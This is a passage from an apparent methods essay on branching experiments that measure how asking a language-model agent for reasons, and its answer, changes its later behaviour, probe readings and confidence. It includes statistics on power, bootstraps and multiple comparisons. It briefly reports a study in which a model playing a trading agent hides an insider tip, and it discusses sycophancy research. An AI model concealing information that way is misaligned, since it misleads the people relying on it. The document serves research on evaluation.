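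Comparing the branches where the agent apologised with those where it defended its plan may not show the effect of apologising, because the agent's response was not randomly assigned. Fresh and Shin (2026) illustrate this problem in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* with an imagined experiment in which people talk to a chatbot set up to be uncivil. A participant who is a therapist calms the conversation down, while one who is an internet troll trades insults and makes it worse. Random assignment shows the effect of being given that chatbot, but not the effect of the incivility participants met, because that depended on who they were, which may also affect the attitudes measured afterwards.

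Saved states let the researcher learn a little more than Fresh and Shin's participants can. If the researcher pools all the branches, the apologies may come mainly from states where the agent was already about to abandon its plan. Among branches from a single state, only chance decides which explanation appears, so comparing apologies with defences within each state and then averaging over states avoids this confound. The researcher still can't attribute the result to the apology itself, because apologetic replies may also be longer or more likely to mention a project rule. To test the apology, the researcher would have to write two versions of a reply that differ only in the apology and transplant them.

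The user's behaviour could also change. Li and colleagues replayed the user messages recorded in the original conversations, but note that a real user might have written something else after a different reply. The same limit applies to the coding agent, because sending an identical next message on every branch isolates the effect on the model and leaves out any effect the explanation would have had on the developer.

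### Why it makes no difference who wrote the answer

Because the tokens in the context determine the next-token probabilities of a model with fixed weights, it makes no difference whether the model sampled those tokens or a researcher's program inserted them. Let h be the history up to the question and a an explanation. Then:

P(Y | h, why, a, written by the model) = P(Y | h, why, a, inserted by the researcher)

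Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this fact in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They had a model answer trivia questions, put each answer into a new prompt and asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They note that the inserted answer yields exactly the same internal representation as one the model has just generated.

This limits what an experiment on later behaviour can reveal about the explanatory mechanism. Write z for that mechanism. The probability of the later outcome is a sum over all possible explanations:

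P(Y | h, why, z) = Σₐ P(a | h, why, z) × P(Y | h, why, a)

The mechanism z appears only in the first factor, the probability of each explanation, so it has no further influence once the words are fixed. If a true memory of the reason and a plausible invention led to exactly the same sentence, the agent would be equally likely to keep its plan in both cases.

The main exception is retained hidden reasoning, which can differ between two branches that show the same explanation. Authorship affects the model only when something in the context indicates it, such as a label. Models were less attached to an earlier choice when the experimenters attributed it to another model, but that label was part of the prompt text.

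A researcher can use this result to check the software. If the model's own explanation has a different effect when pasted into a fresh copy of the state than it had when the model generated it, then either the software is keeping something the researcher has not copied, or the numerical differences described earlier are changing the result. The check has to copy the tokens rather than the text, because software can split the same text into different tokens.

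For the same reason, a weaker effect from a transplanted reply doesn't show that models give more weight to their own words. The transplanted words are different and may fit the plan less well.

To study the mechanism, an experimenter has to change the earlier state and leave the visible text alone. Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between trials where the model was highly confident and trials where it was not, without changing the question or answer. If the reported confidence follows the swapped activations, the report must depend on something other than the visible words.

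Altered activations left in the cache could affect the agent's later behaviour directly. An experimenter who also wants to trace the effect into that behaviour can therefore generate the explanation with the altered activations, then paste its text into an unaltered copy of the state. Any difference in what the agent does next must then have come through the text.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher saves 200 states, each from a different coding task and each just after the agent has announced a plan, and runs ten branches per arm from every state. The agent keeps its plan at these rates:

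| Arm | Rate |
|---|---|
| No question | 0.60 |
| Neutral question, placeholder | 0.61 |
| Reasoning question, placeholder | 0.64 |
| Reasoning question, own explanation | 0.78 |
| Explanation alone | 0.75 |

The effects follow by subtraction:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.78 − 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Question effect | 0.64 − 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Part due to a neutral question | 0.61 − 0.60 | 0.01 |
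| Part due to asking about reasoning | 0.64 − 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Answer effect | 0.78 − 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Explanation alone | 0.75 − 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Question effect with the explanation present | 0.78 − 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Interaction | 0.78 − 0.64 − 0.75 + 0.60 | −0.01 |

The answer accounts for 0.14 or 0.15 of the total change of 0.18, depending on the order of subtraction, so most of the change in this example comes from having the explanation in the context. An agent that volunteered its reasons would keep its plan almost as often as one that was asked for them.

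Some of these differences could be due to chance. To find out, the researcher takes two arms, subtracts one rate from the other within each state, and looks at how much the 200 differences vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.30 for both the question effect and the answer effect. The standard error of the average is then

0.30 / √200 = 0.021

and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.042, on either side of the estimate. For the answer effect this gives 0.098 to 0.182, which is well clear of zero. For the question effect it gives −0.002 to 0.082, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one twice as large as the estimate.

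The interaction, which is the difference between two differences, is even less certain. If those two differences are uncorrelated across states, its standard error is about 0.030 and its interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.05. The two orders of subtraction might therefore give results that differ by more than the example suggests.

The researcher could have predicted the trouble with the question effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Applied to this experiment, it says that detecting a true effect of 0.04 in 80 percent of experiments takes

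(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² / 0.04² ≈ 440 states

With 200 states the researcher would detect it a little less than half the time.

### Why the state is the unit of analysis

If an analyst mistakenly treated the example's 2,000 branches in each arm as independent observations, the standard error of the question effect would be about 0.015. The interval would be roughly 0.01 to 0.07, so the same data would seem to show a clear effect.

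Branches from the same state are not independent, because they share the task, the plan and the conversation so far. If the question changes the agent's behaviour only when the plan is vague, more branches from a state with a vague plan would make the estimate for that state more precise, but no number of them would show how common vague plans are.

With n states and m branches per arm from each, the variance of an estimated effect is

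Var = [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) / m] / n

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect from state to state, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between single branches of the same state in the two arms. This is again Miller's formula, with states in place of test questions and arms in place of models. Adding states shrinks every term, whereas adding branches shrinks only the second.

Suppose ω² is 0.06 and each σ² is 0.15, which for ten branches gives the standard deviation of 0.30 used above. With 200 states, the standard error changes like this:

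| Branches per arm from each state | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.018 |
| No limit | 0.017 |

The first nine extra branches halve the standard error, and the next ninety barely reduce it further. If the researcher instead used the same 2,000 branches per arm on 2,000 states, with one branch each, the standard error would be 0.013. But new states can take more work than new branches, because the researcher has to run an agent up to each one.

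The number of branches worth running depends on which source of variance is larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between answers to the same question was usually larger than variation between questions, so averaging over several answers helped a lot. Wang expects averaging to help more in controlled experiments on similar models, and two arms that use the same model should be more alike than two separate models. But all of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, so a pilot run is a safer guide for an experiment on plans.

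If the readout is the probability of a fixed reply, the variance between branches disappears and one branch per state is enough. An arm with the model's own explanation still needs several branches, because the explanation is sampled. It is better to draw a new explanation for each branch, since continuations from the same explanation share its wording, just as branches share a state.

Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute. In Miller's example with true/false questions, setting it to zero removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature would also change the behaviour the researcher set out to study.

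### Bootstraps and random seeds

A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval that accounts for this structure. The researcher randomly draws 200 states with replacement from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Every arm and branch of a drawn state is included each time it is drawn. The researcher recalculates every effect, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95 percent of the results for each effect as its confidence interval.

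Sometimes the cluster is larger than a state. Martorell and Bianchi asked their questions at every turn of ten-turn conversations, used the same 100 topics for all eight models, and resampled topics whenever they bootstrapped. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov resampled whole scenarios because several differently worded questions shared each one. Ignoring such groups can make standard errors much too small. In one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

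States with more branches can also dominate the average. Li and colleagues ran one branch for each earlier reply they replaced, so longer conversations had more branches. Their average effect was 0.148 when every conversation counted equally and 0.110 when every branch did. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations, and the researcher should choose between them before seeing the results.

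The same experiment is open to regression to the mean. For tasks scored as pass or fail, Li and colleagues selected conversations that had failed, then compared each edited branch with the recorded failure. They reran 60 of the edited branches twice more at temperature zero, and only 43 gave the same class of result all three times. Some of the failed conversations would probably have succeeded on a second try without editing. Running a fresh, unedited branch from each state would have shown how many. Their analysis of 2,973 conversations is less exposed because it did not select for failure.

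Starting matching branches in two arms from the same random seed, with a different seed for each pair, can reduce noise. If both arms then tend to draw high or low together, the shared variation cancels when one arm's result is subtracted from the other's, and the variance of the difference falls by 2c/(mn), where c is the average covariance between matched branches. This works best for short readouts, because once the two branches contain different text, the same random number picks between different words. Reusing one seed for every branch in an arm would be a mistake, since it could produce ten copies of the same continuation. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle but notes that, like averaging, they leave the expected result unchanged.

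Intervals based on the normal approximation, like those in the worked example, may be unreliable when an experiment has few states. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against them when there are fewer than a few hundred datapoints, and for grouped data it proposes a Bayesian model that accounts for the grouping. The answer effect in the example is so large that the choice of method hardly matters. The question effect's interval includes zero by only 0.002, so a different method could easily exclude it.

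### Showing that an effect is small

To show that asking is harmless, the researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the true effect is smaller. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. Shkolnikov required the whole 95 percent interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

The question effect in the example fails this test because its interval reaches 0.082, so the experiment hasn't shown whether the question matters. If the estimate had been zero, 200 states would have been enough to pass. With an estimate of 0.04, the researcher would need about 3,500 states, and the interval would then also exclude zero, which would mean the effect was real but too small to matter by the researcher's standard.

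The right margin depends on the use. A change of 0.05 in how often an agent keeps its plan may be tolerable when developers ask for reasons once a day, but less tolerable when a monitoring program asks after every step.

### Checking that each arm did its job

A null result may also mean that the model missed the intended difference between conditions. Shkolnikov had a model play a trading agent that had received an insider tip, and varied whether hiding the tip would save or lose the agent's profits. On separate branches, he asked the model whether naming the source would lose the profits. In the conditions that mattered, the answers fell below the standard he had set, so he reported the comparison as exploratory and did not draw the conclusion it was meant to test.

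The coding experiment needs similar checks. The "own explanation" should contain a reason, but some replies may be refusals or promises to start again. The researcher can count these replies but shouldn't simply drop their branches, because a state that produces many refusals may differ from the others, and dropping its branches would then make the arms no longer comparable. The researcher should also use a separate branch to ask the model what its plan is, to check that it still has one to keep.

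### Allowing for many comparisons

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and each extra model, question wording or readout multiplies the number. If there were no real effect in any of 32 independent comparisons, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 81 percent of the time.

Shkolnikov applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction to each group of preregistered hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The correction checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first failure. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. In the worked example, the answer effect passes easily, but the question effect has a p-value of about 0.06, which is above 0.025, so testing stops there.

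Martorell and Bianchi tested 32 combinations of model and concept and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It allows a few false positives so that fewer real effects are missed, which suits a broad search for models or wordings where asking makes a difference. Holm's method is better for an experiment with two or three central claims, provided the researcher names those claims before running the branches.

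## What the question does before any answer is given

The message "Why did you choose this plan? Answer in one sentence." interrupts the agent's task, fixes the form of its next reply and brings up the plan. It also implies that the agent chose the plan for a reason. Any of these features could change what the agent does next, and the question effect, Y(why, placeholder) − Y(none, none), includes the effects of all of them.

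A researcher can separate them by asking a different question in each arm, with each question adding one feature to the previous one. The same placeholder reply follows every question.

| Question | Feature added |
|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | Interruption |
| "What is the capital of Peru? Answer in one sentence." | Reply format |
| "What does your plan cover? Answer in one sentence." | Topic |
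| "Why did you choose this plan? Answer in one sentence." | Suggestion that a reason exists |

Suppose the agent keeps its plan in 60 percent of branches without a question, and in 61, 61, 63 and 64 percent after the four questions in the table. The features then contribute 1, 0, 2 and 1 percentage points, for a total question effect of 4 points. Adding the features in a different order could give a different split, as with the question and the answer. The steps also don't perfectly isolate the features. "Did you have a reason for this plan?" would mention reasons without assuming that one exists, but the agent might treat it as criticism.

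Measuring effects this small in behaviour requires a large sample. With the standard deviation of 0.30 from the earlier worked example, an experiment would need about 7,000 states to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Internal activations can show much larger changes, and the most detailed experiment on the question effect used them.

### How a rating question changes the probe's reading

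Martorell and Bianchi tested eight chat models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday matters, such as packing for a move. The other forty, such as another rejected job application, were meant to evoke a particular state. The researchers built probes for four contrasts: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning.

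After every reply they started a separate branch with a question such as "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" and told the model to output only the number. They read the probe in three main places:

- before the question, averaged over the model's last reply
- after the question, at the token that opens the answer
- after the user's real next message, at the token that opens the model's next reply in the original conversation

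The last two readings differ only in the user message just before them. Neither needs a placeholder, because the model has not answered yet, so the difference between them is the effect of the question's text on the internal state, compared with an ordinary message:

shift = (mean after question − mean after real message) / standard deviation after real message

Across the 32 combinations of model and concept, the median size of this shift was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last response, with the same scale and the same instruction to output only a number, also produced a median of 3.1. Averaged over the eight models, the shifts were:

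| Probe | Question about the state itself | Question about length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.04 |
| Interested | −5.27 | −5.23 | −0.04 |
| Focused | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.34 |
| Impulsive | 2.96 | 2.74 | 0.22 |

Four other questions, including one about how the user seemed to feel, gave similar results, with medians between 2.8 and 3.1.

Individual models varied a lot around the averages. For the focus probe, the shift ranged from −4.8 in one LLaMA model to +3.8 in the largest Gemma model, so a rating question doesn't generally make models less focused, even by the probe's own measure.

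The question also changed how the conversations scored relative to each other. Martorell and Bianchi found a median correlation of 0.50 between probe scores at the openings of two successive replies with no rating question in between. The correlation between the opening of the answer to a rating question and the opening of the real next reply was only 0.12, or 0.15 for the question about length. Adding the same amount to every score would not have changed the correlation. The fall is large, especially since the second pair has more of the conversation in common. Both of its openings come after the model's latest reply, whereas one of the two successive openings comes before it.

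### What the ratings tracked

If a rating reflects the state before the question, it should be higher in conversations where the probe's score was higher at that point. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changes, on average, for each standard deviation of the probe's score, after adjusting for how both drift over the conversation.

| Concept | Before the question | After the real next message | After the question about length | After the concept's own question |
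|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Among the combinations of model and concept with a significant positive association, the probe explained an average of 2.0 percent of the rating's variance before the question and 13.6 percent after it. But these averages cover different sets, 13 combinations before and 19 after. Across all 32 combinations, the averages are 1.0 and 8.4 percent. The probe still explains more after the question, although most of the variance remains unexplained in both cases.

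The ratings also diverged from the models' state before the question as the conversations went on. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points, while the happiness probe's reading before the question fell by 0.63 standard deviations. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that the models were getting happier.

Changing the tense of the question barely helped. When Martorell and Bianchi asked how the model had felt while writing its last response, the association with the earlier probe reading rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for three concepts, did not change significantly for happiness, and never exceeded 0.11.

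### Whether the shift comes from introspection

Most of the shift of 3.1 standard deviations seems to come from asking the model for a rating in this format. The question about length caused almost the same shift without mentioning any feeling, so the shift is unlikely to result from the model disturbing its feelings by examining them.

One possible reason is the way the researchers built the probes. For the bored pole of the interest probe, they told the model to keep its responses minimal and avoid exploring details. A model about to output a single digit is also about to give a minimal response, whatever the digit refers to. This could help explain why the interest probe moved furthest, and towards boredom. Similarly, the instructions for the impulsive pole called for quick action with minimal deliberation, and that probe moved towards impulsiveness. The experiment did not test this explanation.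 A good test would add an ordinary request for a bare number, such as a baggage allowance in kilograms, and an open question about feelings that the model could answer at length.

Those extra arms would also separate the effect of the format from the effect of the interruption. The real next messages continued the conversation and could be answered normally, whereas every rating question changed the subject and required a digit as the answer. Comparing the two therefore measures both effects together.

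The topic of the question may still matter more than the similar medians suggest. In the smallest Gemma model, the focus probe moved by −0.8 after the question about focus and by −1.8 after the one about length. The table's scale also makes such differences look small, because it is based on the spread of scores after ordinary messages. In a typical combination of model and concept, scores after a question were only a fifth as spread out, so a gap of 0.2 on the table's scale is about one standard deviation among them. By that measure, changing the topic could matter a good deal, even though it adds little to the average shift.

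The ratings also tracked the probe much better after their own question than after the one about length, so the activations carried something specific to the topic. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe at the start of the answer may partly detect the rating the model is about to give, since the activations there produce the digit. The topic-specific signal therefore need not be a feeling that the model consulted.

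To test whether the probed directions affect the rating, they steered the models by adding a direction to the activations during a run. Steering moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations and the opposite way in two. In the two small LLaMA models where they also tried random directions, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 random ones in only four of eight cases. So the probed directions can influence the rating, but in small models many other disturbances can too.

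The ratings were also loosely linked to the states they named. A rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The model's ratings of its own focus were more closely associated with its ratings of the user's focus than with its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. A self-report based on privileged access to one particular state should be more specific to that state.

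### Whether the earlier state is lost

The model can still draw on its earlier activations after the question, so a shift at the start of the answer does not show that the question erased anything. Martorell and Bianchi found some sign that the conversation still mattered. Across conversations, the correlation between the rating and the probe reading after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 over turns seven to ten. If the question had completely replaced the state, conversation length should have made no difference.

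In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they also steered during only part of the run. Steering towards happiness throughout the conversation and the question gave a rating 0.46 points higher than steering equally towards sadness. The difference was −0.01 points when they steered only before the question and 0.47 when they steered only from the question onward. Interest and impulsiveness followed the same pattern. But for focus, steering only before the question produced a difference of 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 for steering throughout, so earlier activations can sometimes influence the rating.

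These results suggest that this model's ratings draw little on the probed direction in earlier activations. The model could still keep the relevant information in some other form, as Kumaran and colleagues found for confidence.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the question changes later behaviour. The researchers removed every question and answer before the conversation continued, so the model never wrote a later reply with a rating question still in its context. A shift at the start of a one-digit answer might disappear once the user returned to packing for the move. The researchers could test this by leaving the question and a placeholder in the conversation, adding the real next message, and comparing the model's reply with the original.

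To save computing power, they took all their measurements on copies of the models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have affected both the probes and the ratings. Most of the conversations came from versions of the models hosted elsewhere, so the reading before the question comes from a compressed copy processing a reply it might not have written. Every question used the same template, and each concept had a single wording for each type of question. The models could not reason before answering. The shift got slightly smaller in larger models, by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in the LLaMA family and 0.11 in the Gemma family, but it was still about 3 standard deviations in the 27-billion-parameter model. Extending these trends to the much larger models in commercial use would be risky.

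### Asking for confidence along with an answer

Asking a model for a self-report does not always change the result being studied. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 30 open models that answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. On the eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, they compared these ratings with the probability that the model gave its chosen answer. To check whether asking for confidence changed that probability, they removed the request from the prompt. Accuracy did not change, and in the models trained to follow instructions, no measure they tested changed significantly.

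The accuracy result is consistent with the large shifts in the probe readings, because Zhang and colleagues measured the answer to a separate task, while the probe measured the state just before the rating. A question can strongly affect the reply to it and hardly affect the answer to a separate task. The accuracy result is more relevant to the worry that asking for confidence will make a model worse at its job, though it would be stronger with a margin set in advance.

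Zhang and colleagues found that putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text at the start of the prompt raised the stated confidence in each case and weakened its association with the answer's probability. The irrelevant text was a neutral control, and its effect showed that part of the increase could come from adding any text at all. If the researchers had tested only approval, they might have concluded that praise makes models more confident. Telling the model to base its rating on its internal probabilities did not significantly improve the association.

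### Asking for an explanation along with a decision

The effect of the question is harder to isolate when a user asks for a decision and an explanation in the same message. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared three versions of a message in an experiment on risky choices with 20 models. The first asked only for the letter "A" or "B", the second for the letter plus "one brief sentence for explanation", and the third for the letter plus "a brief mathematical explanation".

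The choices came from three pairs of gambles. In one pair, option A gave an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and option B gave 3,500 for certain. The expected value of A is 0.80 × 5,000 = 4,000, so an agent that cares only about the average payoff picks A, or B if the amounts are losses. In another pair, the expected values were 33 and 32.64, so it is hard to tell which option is better without calculating. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model saw stated probabilities or a list of past payoffs. This gave 324 prompts per model, and they ran each one ten times.

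They then correlated each model's choices with those of the payoff-maximising agent. The effect of the request depended on the type of model, but it did not divide neatly between conversational and reasoning models.

| Models | One sentence, compared with no explanation | Mathematical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most conversational models | Closer to the rational agent | Often less close than with one sentence |
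| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | Less close | Less close than with no explanation |
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think, Qwen2.5-Math 7B (reasoning) | Little change | Little change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | Closer | Less close than with one sentence |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think (reasoning) | No difference | Marked change |

The researchers describe reasoning models as insensitive to explanations, but only four of the seven fit that description. Asking for mathematics often helped less than asking for one sentence, which is surprising because the right choice depends on a multiplication. The researchers suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may respond to a request for mathematics by writing more without reasoning any better.

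Their measure of how consistent a model is across the three requests also needs a control. For each choice problem, they took the gap between the highest and lowest rates of choosing one option under the three requests, then averaged these gaps over all the problems. Random variation creates a gap even if the requests have no effect. With ten replies per request, a model that picks each option half the time would show an average gap of about 0.27, while a model that always picks the same option would show none. Conversational models were less decisive, so some of their apparent sensitivity to explanations may be noise. The researchers say that using 50 replies made little qualitative difference, but the simplest check would be to collect three sets of replies to the same request and calculate the gap in the same way.

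The researchers also excluded replies without a valid choice from the choice rates, and they capped replies at 1,024 tokens. If mathematical explanations hit this limit more often, the three rates would be based on sets of replies that were selected differently.

Even with perfect measurements, the comparison could not separate the effect of the request from the effect of the explanation. The instruction did not specify whether the answer or the explanation had to come first, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* lists this among its limitations. If a model writes "A" and then its explanation, the explanation cannot have affected the choice, so any change must have come from the request. If it writes the explanation first, the explanation is in the context when it picks the letter and may have changed the choice. The survey on affordable housing by Cai and colleagues has a similar problem, since the models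 in its explanation condition wrote their reasons before they answered.

For a conversational model, a researcher could specify the order of the answer and the reason, and use three arms. Suppose a model picks the better gamble in 50 percent of branches when asked for a letter only, in 55 percent when asked for a letter followed by a reason, and in 70 percent when asked for a reason followed by a letter. The request for a reason then accounts for 5 points by itself. The other 15 come from writing the reason first, plus any effect of changing the instruction about order.

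This would not work for a reasoning model, which may write hundreds of hidden words before its visible letter in all three arms. The request could change that hidden reasoning, and so change the choice even when the visible explanation comes last. To measure the effect of the request alone, the researcher would have to turn the hidden reasoning off, if possible, or insert the same reasoning in every arm. But turning it off may itself change the choices, and inserting the same reasoning blocks one way the request could affect them.

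## What the answer does once it stands in the conversation

After a model has answered "Why did you choose this plan?", everything it does next depends partly on that answer. The answer effect, Y(why, own) − Y(why, placeholder), measures how much difference the answer makes. The answer could affect later behavior in at least three ways. It may add information, as when a coding agent writes "the tests depend on this module" and so puts a fact into its context that it might otherwise have overlooked. It may commit the model to a position, so that the agent keeps its plan because it has just defended it. Or it may lengthen the context, which moves the code and the instructions further back regardless of the answer's content.

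Different replies after the same question can separate these routes:

| Reply after the question | Information | Commitment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short placeholder | No | No | Short |
| Placeholder repeated to the explanation's length | No | No | Full |
| "I chose to repair this module first." | Little | Yes | Short |
| Text that claims careful thought but gives no reason | No | Yes | Full |
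| The explanation, labelled as another model's | Yes | Weaker | Full |
| The model's own explanation | Yes | Yes | Full |

If the long placeholder has no more effect than the short one, length is not responsible. If the explanation works equally well under another model's name, commitment is not needed. If text without a reason works as well as the explanation, the information in the explanation adds nothing. The routes can interact, so the differences may not add up to the answer effect.

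### Replacing a model's earlier replies

Li and colleagues ran the two placeholder arms on 627 tasks from six families, including programming, function calling and school mathematics. A simulated user revealed each task bit by bit, and each of five models replied after every message. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with "Acknowledged" in place of every reply except the last, which the model wrote again.

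Across 2,973 conversations, the models did slightly worse on average with their own replies in the conversation than with placeholders, scoring 0.550 versus 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer effect, which is the own-reply score minus the placeholder score, is therefore −0.027, with a 95 percent interval of −0.041 to −0.013.

The effect varied widely around the average, both by task and by model. Replacement raised the score by 0.223 on function calls and lowered it by 0.133 on programming. It lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.149, while the other four models gained. Perhaps earlier replies in a programming task contain a draft that the last reply can build on, whereas an early guess at a function call tends to mislead. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

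On the pass-or-fail tasks, replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain was 108 successes among 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. This is a better guide to the average effect of replacement than the share of failures that became successes, about half, because random variation between two runs would also produce changes in both directions, in roughly equal numbers.

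On the 264 conversations in the length check described earlier, the short replacement raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. The best estimate is therefore that length had almost no effect, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so shortening could still account for about half of the gain. Length was also matched by counting words separated by spaces, and a line of code can pack many tokens into one such word, so the length-matched replacement may still have had fewer tokens than the original.

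Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all its later ones. They did this only for conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole task at once. On pass-or-fail tasks, this meant it had passed with the whole task but failed in the conversation. On other tasks, its score had to be at least 0.10 lower. They selected 237 of 977 such conversations, and at least one replacement helped in 63.7 percent of those selected. With every conversation weighted equally, replacing the reply changed nothing at 57.6 percent of positions, helped at 31.5 percent and hurt at 10.8 percent. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect.

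Besides the regression to the mean described earlier, there are other reasons to treat the 63.7 percent figure with caution. Each conversation had about six replacements. If each replacement independently had a 10 percent chance of improving the result by luck, 47 percent of conversations would improve at least once. The design also skews the balance between helpful and harmful positions, because a pass-or-fail conversation that has already failed cannot get worse. Every harmful replacement therefore came from the two task families with graded scores.

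Replaying fixed user messages also creates mismatches. The simulated user wrote each message in response to what the model had said, so a recorded message might answer a question that is missing from the replay because "Acknowledged" replaced the model's reply.

More importantly, these replies were ordinary work, not requested explanations. They contained drafts and guesses, which can carry a mistake into the final answer. An explanation usually contains less work on the task and more about the model's position. The experiment makes it plausible that an explanation affects later work, but the effect could differ in size and even direction.

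### Showing or hiding the first answer

Commitment is easier to isolate when the earlier reply is a bare choice, since a bare choice carries almost no information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked for its final answer in a second message. That message described a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The second model's advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. The first answer either stayed in the conversation or was replaced with "xx".

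Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was shown. When the answer was shown and the advice was blanked out, the model never changed its answer. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in that option by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the hidden condition, the model has no record of its first answer, so it answers afresh, and "changing its mind" only loosely describes a different second answer. At a temperature of 1, two fresh answers will often differ. A model that chose one of two options 77 percent of the time on every question would give different answers on two independent tries 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35 percent of the time. GPT-4o's rate with a hidden answer and no advice was 35.2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent when the answer was visible.

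Contradicting advice produced a different pattern:

| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When GPT-4o's earlier answer was visible in the conversation, it almost always stuck to that answer if nobody disagreed, but seeing the answer did little to prevent a change if somebody did. A researcher who measures only one of these situations could badly misjudge how much a visible answer makes the model stick to it.

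To check whether the model was just copying the answer already in the conversation, the experimenters gave Gemma 3 12B the easy task of saying which of two numbers was even, and put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model changed that answer in 74.5 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent when the earlier turn held its own correct answer, a difference that copying alone cannot explain.

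When the experimenters attributed the visible answer to another model, showing it no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The model changed a visible answer in 33.2 percent of trials and a hidden one in 31.3 percent. This counts against the information route. Another model's answer is at least weak new evidence about a city's latitude, while a model's own unexplained answer gives it no information that it could not work out again. If the visible answer had its effect by providing information, the effect should have been larger when the answer was attributed to another model.

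The message with the new label also differed in other ways, since it gave the first model's accuracy as unknown. The main comparison has a similar flaw. In one arm the user told the model that it could see its original answer above, and in the other that "xx" had replaced it. Announcing the deletion may encourage a fresh answer. Using identical messages in both arms would avoid the problem.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) offers a tighter comparison, because it keeps the answer's words the same and changes only the speaker. Six open-weight models assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to an answer in their own turn than to the identical answer from a user. But a model could rate its answer as more likely to be right without acting any differently. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, looked for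 a bias towards earlier choices across 19 models, so the tendency is not limited to the latitude task.

None of these comparisons matches length as exactly as the Yes-or-No experiment in *Written Once, Read Differently*, where the two conversations differ by a single token. "Is chess a sport?" might come before "Is chess physically demanding?" The measure is

coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes after a first No

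Both conversations have the same number of tokens, so length cannot contribute. The experiment covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open-weight models. In every model, removing one direction from the activations, the same one for all topics, left at most 17 percent of the coupling. Removing a random direction left most of it.

This shows that even a one-word answer leaves a usable trace in the model's state. It is less clear whether the trace is a commitment, because the model may simply be using the answer as information. Someone who learns that chess counts as a sport has some reason to think it physically demanding, whoever said so. An arm with the same Yes or No in the user's message would help to separate these explanations. An arm with a placeholder in place of the answer would show the effect of giving any answer at all, which comparing Yes with No does not measure.

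### Whether reasons hold a choice in place better than the choice alone

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, directly compared a bare choice with a justified one. They gave models 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. In the main comparison, they wrote a verdict into the model's own turn, either alone, with a rationale generated by the same model, or with a rationale twice as long. They then asked for the verdict again, either immediately or after a line of pushback such as "I don't think your answer is right."

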